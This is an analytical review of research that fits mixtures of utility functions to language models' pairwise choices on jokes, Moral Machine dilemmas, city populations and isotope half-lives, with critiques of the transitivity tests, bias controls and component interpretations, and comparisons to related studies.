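Only one group appears to have fitted a mixture of utility functions to individual language models' repeated choices and tested whether it predicts unseen answers better than one utility function. Chawla and colleagues found that the mixture often does, with between one and nearly five components depending on the model and the question. They describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted total produces each answer. They argue that millions of people with incompatible values wrote the training text, and that annotators with different values then gave the feedback that shaped the finished model.

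### Seven models and four questions

They chose seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked each one four questions about sets of 50 items.

| Task | Items | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Random jokes from a collection of 4,030 that people had rated | Which joke is funnier? |
| Moral Machine | Pedestrians, each a type of person with a crossing signal | Which person should be sacrificed? |
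| City populations | US cities at least 3,000 residents apart in size | Which city has the greater population? |
| Half-lives | Radioactive isotopes | Which isotope has the longer half-life? |

The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should hit. The two factual tasks have correct answers, so a well-informed model should show no cycles on them.

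Two of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. The researchers used each wording with both orders of the items, making eight conditions. For every pair, they sampled M answers per condition at each model's default temperature and discarded answers that named neither option. They don't report M, which determines how small a misfit their tests can detect.

### The test for a single ordering

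The first analysis asks whether one ordering with noise could have produced the win rates. It does not assume that the noise is logistic or normal:

1. Average each item's win rates against the other 49. This average is the item's Borda count.
2. Take every set of three items in order of their Borda counts, i, j and k. Record how far i's win rate over k falls below the larger of the other two rates, or zero if it doesn't. Average these shortfalls over all 19,600 triples.
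3. Fit a curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the difference between the two Borda counts. The curve may have any shape that never falls, and it equals 0.5 when the difference is zero.
4. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers per pair, and compute the average shortfall in each.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets with an average shortfall at least as large as the real one.

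The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test within each of the eight conditions and tabulated the results for 27 combinations of model and task. The shortfall exceeded its simulated average in every condition. The median excess was largest for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, at 0.092, or about nine percentage points of win rate. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.0002, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

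A large excess of strong-transitivity failures counts against the Bradley–Terry model but not against a Thurstonian model with unequal variances. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review the researchers cite, says that the Thurstone models satisfy strong transitivity "as presented so far", meaning the versions it has just described. Failures of weak transitivity would rule out the unequal-variance model too. The researchers say they report those failures, but their table has no column for them. The table's second statistic checks whether the product of the three win rates around a cycle is the same in both directions, which is a property of the Bradley–Terry model in particular.

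They adapted the test from Singh and Davidov (2024), *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, which shows that choices can depart from a single scale well before they form a cycle. Singh and Davidov split any table of comparisons into a part that fixed scores can explain and a cyclic part. In their three-option example, i leads j by α + β, j leads k by α + β, and i leads k by 2α − β, where α is the strength of the ranking and β the strength of the cycle. Strong transitivity fails once β exceeds half of α, but the majority choices form a cycle only once β exceeds twice α. If the leads are log-odds, with α = 1 and β = 0.8, i beats j 86% of the time, j beats k 86% of the time, and i beats k 77% of the time. These choices violate strong transitivity, but the majority still ranks i above j and j above k.

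### Three weaknesses in the test

The simulated data depend on the assumption that differences between Borda counts can stand in for differences between scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that holds when the scores are close together. But language models often answer a pair the same way nearly every time, which requires scores that are far apart.

Suppose 50 items follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3. Two items in the middle whose scores differ by 1 have Borda counts about 0.12 apart. Near the top, where items beat almost everything, the same difference gives Borda counts only about 0.05 apart. A Borda gap of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 0.60 in the middle and 0.73 near the top, but the curve gives both pairs the same rate. The simulated answers then contain too much sampling noise for some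 pairs and too little for others. Since the true model and the curve both satisfy strong transitivity, this error can only be about as large as the sampling noise. It could explain some of the small excesses near 0.01, but hardly the excess of 0.092. Running the test on artificial answers from a single widely spread Bradley–Terry model would show how often it rejects a correct hypothesis.

The controls for order are weaker than they look. A constant position bias can produce violations within a single order but not in the pooled answers, so the pooled test is better evidence against such a bias. A position bias that varies between pairs could produce violations in both.

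Labels are a more serious gap. The researchers replaced A and B with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the letters once per pair, before looping over wordings and orders, and each letter stays with its item. A model that prefers some letters would then favour the same item in every answer about that pair. Suppose the horse, the kayak and the parrot score 2, 1 and 0, and the parrot gets a letter that adds 1.5 logits when it faces the horse. The horse's win rate against the parrot falls from 0.88 to 0.62, below its 0.73 against the kayak, and strong transitivity fails in all eight conditions. According to the text, the letters are sampled "at inference time", so the code may redraw them more often than the algorithm implies. The researchers say that the test could be repeated for fixed labels, but that they concentrated on wording and order.

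### How many components the fits found

The mixture assigns each answer to one of at most five Bradley–Terry components, each with some probability of a random answer. Chawla and colleagues added the random answers because language models often say they are picking at random when given hard ethical choices. Three prior distributions keep the fit stable. The prior on the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1, the prior on the rate of random answering is centred on one half, and the component weights follow a Dirichlet process cut off at five components.

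They report an effective number of components,

k_eff = exp( −Σ w_k ln w_k ),

where w_k is the weight of component k. One component with all the weight gives 1, and five equal components give 5. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 1.84. The table shows the average of this number over the posterior distribution. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the convergence checks.

| Respondent | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
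|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The component count is above 1.5 in 19 of the 28 fits to language models and between 1.00 and 1.11 in the other nine. The method therefore doesn't always find several components, which is somewhat reassuring because a prior with a fixed concentration parameter tends to overcount them as data accumulate.

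The researchers don't say which value of that parameter, γ, they used for these fits, but they tried 0.1 and 0.5 in their simulations. They approximate the prior expected number of occupied components as γ ln(1 + m/γ), where m is the number of answers. Even if M were 1, each data set would have 9,800 answers, giving about 1.1 components for γ = 0.1 and 4.9 for γ = 0.5. Most of these components would be tiny, because the first one has an expected weight of 91% or 67%. Counts near 5 therefore go against the prior under either value.

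Four fits have component counts above 4, the highest being 4.89 and 4.86. The 4.89 is for DeepSeek on the Moral Machine, where five components have weights of roughly 16% to 24% each. When a fit uses every component allowed, the components may be compensating for a wrong noise distribution. In the researchers' simulations, recovery was also weakest with five true components.

Two components with equal weights are the simplest explanation for GPT-OSS 20B's counts of 1.99 on half-lives and 2.00 on jokes. But a language model with one utility function and a strong position bias could produce the same counts, since exactly half the answers come from each order. The researchers could check for this by adding a position term to both statistical models.

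That check matters because the mixture is fitted without information about the order or the wording. The controls applied only to the transitivity test. The elicitation algorithm adds the answers from all eight conditions to a single table of wins, and the likelihood uses only that table. The fits therefore pool answers from a model playing a comedian with answers from the same model playing no role.

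The intervals around the counts are very narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek on the Moral Machine. Because weights and rates of random answering can trade off, a language model that often answered at random should have a wide interval. Either the estimated rates of random answering are low, or the sampler did not explore the alternatives. The intervals are also calculated as if the form of the statistical model were correct, so they don't include uncertainty from pooling or the choice of noise.

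### Violations without components, and components without violations

If mixtures explain the intransitive choices, models with larger violations should tend to need more components. But across the 27 combinations in both tables, the rank correlation between the excess shortfall and the effective number of components is only about 0.2.

| Model and task | Excess shortfall | Effective components |
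|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 0.011 | 3.12 |

Gemma 4 31B fails the test for a single ordering on all four tasks, but its best-fitting mixture has only one component on three of them. The exception is jokes, where its violations are the smallest of any model's. The comparison is imperfect because the shortfalls are medians within conditions, while the component counts come from pooled answers. But where the test rejects a single ordering and the best mixture has one component, combining several orderings does not explain the intransitivity. The cause must be something that neither the single-ordering model nor the mixture includes, such as unequal noise, comparison on several dimensions, or a preference for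 particular letters.

The opposite mismatch is less surprising, because a mixture can satisfy strong transitivity, as in the 70/30 example. But it does weaken the researchers' argument that unexplained cycles are evidence of several orderings.

### Prediction on held-out pairs

The strongest evidence for the mixture comes from cross-validation. Chawla and colleagues randomly divided each task's 1,225 pairs into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups, predicted the win rates in the fifth, and repeated this until they had held out every group once.

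The comparison used mean squared error to score a standard Bradley–Terry model, the same model with random answering, and the mixture. A mixture can gain an advantage merely by making less extreme predictions. Including the Bradley–Terry model with random answering and using squared error both reduce that advantage.

The mixture matched or beat both one-component models in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. The researchers show the sizes of the gains only in a chart, with intervals for how much they varied between the five groups.

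The paper concludes that the mixture does better exactly where the data have the structure it was designed to capture, because the fits on jokes and city populations are "near-unimodal". Its table contradicts that description. Five of the seven models have component counts above 1.5 on jokes, and four have counts above 2 on city populations, including OLMo 3 7B at 4.86. The fits on these two tasks often found several components that barely improved prediction, so a count above one is not enough to show that the extra components are useful.

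The gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine are harder to dismiss. Letter preferences can't explain them, because a random letter in one pair carries no information about another pair. Some of the gain could still come from assuming the wrong noise distribution. Position bias, for example, distorts the pooled win rates in a regular way, which a mixture can learn from some pairs and apply to others. The curve from the transitivity test would be a good baseline, since it assumes one ordering but lets win rates rise with the utility gap in any shape. If the mixture also beat that curve on held-out pairs, the wrong noise distribution couldn't explain the whole gain.

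The other obvious alternative to the mixture is a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item. With 50 items it has 98 free parameters, while the five-component mixture with random answering has 254. For Qwen 3.6 35B on the Moral Machine, the researchers also plot predicted against observed win rates and find the mixture better calibrated than a single component. That plot uses the same answers the models were fitted to, so we would expect the more flexible model to do better.

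### The components on the Moral Machine

Gemma 4 31B's choices fit a single component, which favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues call this a vulnerability-protective ethic. People's answers split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ranking (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, favors sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking.

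The human result is a check on the method, because the answers come from many people and we would expect a mixture of different rankings. But the weights are shares of answers, so they do not show that 26% of people hold the second ethic.

Gemma 3 12B has two components, with weights of roughly 63% and 37%, and neither has a clear moral reading. One spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The researchers call this model the most internally heterogeneous of the three respondents they plot, based on the distance between its two components' scores. The correlation between its overall ranking and Gemma 4's is only 0.06. They take this difference as a sign that alignment improves with scale, but Gemma 4 is both newer and larger than Gemma 3, and comparing two models can't separate the effects of age and size.

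The researchers then compare components across models. Two models' overall rankings may agree while some pairs of components disagree, as for Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B. The overall rankings may also disagree while some pairs agree, as for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. This second pattern can easily appear by chance when there are many pairs to compare. Two models with five components each have 25 pairs, and with 50 items the best match among 25 unrelated pairs would typically reach a rank correlation of about 0.28. A claim that two models share a hidden ethic needs a correlation well above that, in components with enough weight for the fit to recover their scores reliably.

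### Plural values or confusion

Several components also appear on the factual tasks, where there are no competing values. Eight of the 14 factual fits have component counts above 1.5, compared with 11 of the 14 fits on jokes and the Moral Machine. Chawla and colleagues interpret the components as coherent systems of value on value-laden questions, but as "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items, on factual questions.

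The researchers' best example is Denver, the 19th largest US city. It ranks third in two of the components fitted to DeepSeek's choices, which have weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in the component with the most weight. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7% for all triples in that data set. Elsewhere the researchers give DeepSeek's overall violation rate on cities as 42%, perhaps because they counted violations differently. Qwen 2.5 14B shows a similar inconsistency about Louisville.

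An error about one city can occur without a second ranking of all fifty. If Denver ranks third in 41% of DeepSeek's answers and 41st in the rest, it should beat cities between those two places about 41% of the time, whatever their size. It should almost never beat New York and almost always beat the smallest cities in the set. Under a single Thurstonian utility function in which only Denver has a very large variance, Denver's win rate would rise more gradually as the opposing city gets smaller. With invented values, Denver might win 16% of the time against the largest city, 44% against one in the middle, and 75% against the smallest. Denver's 49 win rates would show which description fits better.

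On the half-life task, four models have several components and three have one. The researchers suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several guesses, while models with no knowledge settle on a single uninformative ranking. But on city populations, they expect a well-calibrated model to have a single component. A single component can therefore mean either knowledge or ignorance, and comparing each fitted ranking with the true half-lives would show which it is. The researchers made this comparison for three models on city populations, where the scores tracked the true sizes closely for DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B but only weakly for Qwen 2.5 14B.

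The fits use the same likelihood for moral and factual questions, so the label "value" or "error" comes from what the question was about, not from the mixture. OLMo's count of 4.86 on city populations, a factual task, is higher than every count on the Moral Machine except DeepSeek's. A count of two or more on a moral question is therefore not, by itself, evidence of plural values.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate several orderings from correlated noise without modelling the correlations. They also acknowledge that the logistic curve is an assumption, and suggest a more flexible function that could also take account of order. They say they have no independent evidence that the components exist, and propose to look for it by sorting the models' written reasoning into topics or by studying the models' internal activations.

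Several of the models reason before they answer, so sorting their written reasoning by component would be the more direct test. If one component favors vulnerable people and another favors high-status people, the reasoning before the first component's answers should mention vulnerability more often. A single answer is usually weak evidence of which component produced it, but the evidence can be strong when two components disagree sharply about a pair, such as an executive and a child. No one appears to have published this analysis, a reply to the paper, or a replication of its fits.

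### Other work with mixtures

Other researchers have used or considered mixtures for single language models, but for a different purpose. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) analysed language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and used a finite-mixture method to score how well each game matched classic strategies. The components are strategies, which specify what to do after each history of play, and two different strategies can serve the same utility function. The method scores each game as a whole, which is more informative than treating each move separately. But the reported scores are averages over games, so a score of 0.5 for a strategy could mean that half the games followed it or that every game followed it in part.

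*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a version of prospect theory to language models' choices between gambles. It mentions mixtures as an alternative but notes that identifiability and the amount of data needed limit such comparisons, and it treats its own estimates as a compact summary of behaviour. Reusens and colleagues thought a mixed logit was unwarranted for one language model. They fitted a single logit to all their data because they wanted to explain choices, not predict them, so they have no held-out score to compare with a mixture's.

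In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce a language model's choices, without estimating the components. They gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 the gambles from Tversky's experiment and a later one. The test used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the odds and prizes, and 20 answers per pair, half in each order. For each case they computed two Bayes factors, which compare how probable the answers are under two models. One compared mixtures of rankings with unrestricted win rates, and the other compared weak transitivity with unrestricted win rates.

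Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence of intransitive choice, all for versions tuned for chat or instructions. This result only weakly supports mixtures, because a model that answers at random also satisfies both conditions. So does a model that always picks the first gamble, because Song and colleagues pooled choices from the two presentation orders before the test.

When members of the same group treated the two orders separately, mixtures did much worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two violations was worse, each breaking one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The short scenarios came in six blocks, from more to less severe, and each block appeared in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The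 researchers read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer instead of sampling.

| Condition | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The majority choices follow one ranking | 36 |
| Every choice follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives the probabilities | 13 |

If the majority choice on each of the 21 pairs were a coin flip, only about one set in 400 would follow a ranking, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would give. The order is still weak, as the second row shows. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight decisive sets. DeepSeek followed one ranking in nine of its 12 sets, but never decisively. No model satisfied the mixture condition in more than five sets, and Gemini and Llama 4 never did.

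Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of language models drawing from several transitive rankings, and that one ranking usually explains the choices that are transitive. The comparison slightly favors a single ranking, which passes if each probability is on the right side of one half, whereas a mixture has to match the probabilities themselves. When the probabilities are read directly, a failure can't be due to sampling error, but a small violation may count the same as a large one. The order of the options also had a large effect. Reversing it changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's blocks, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad. A position bias would make choices fail the mixture condition whether they came from one utility function or several.

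The researchers then averaged each pair's 12 probabilities. Four of the five models then satisfied both the single-ranking condition and the mixture condition, and ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini satisfied the mixture condition after averaging, though it had failed that condition in all 12 separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact.

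Their result is the reverse of Chawla and colleagues' argument that pooling several transitive orderings creates cycles. Both can happen. If mixtures of rankings can produce each of several tables of win rates, a mixture can also produce their average. But a mixture may also fit the pooled counts from several conditions when no mixture fits any condition separately. For example, if a model cycles one way when the items appear in one order and the other way when they are reversed, the pooled win rates are all one half, and a mixture fits them perfectly.

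It is unknown whether this happened in the fits to jokes, pedestrians, cities and isotopes. The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Wasson and colleagues ran their models without reasoning and averaged over different scenarios as well as both orders, while the other group kept the same 50 items in all eight conditions. Because those items were fixed, researchers could check the triangle inequalities in each condition using the existing answers, before refitting a mixture.
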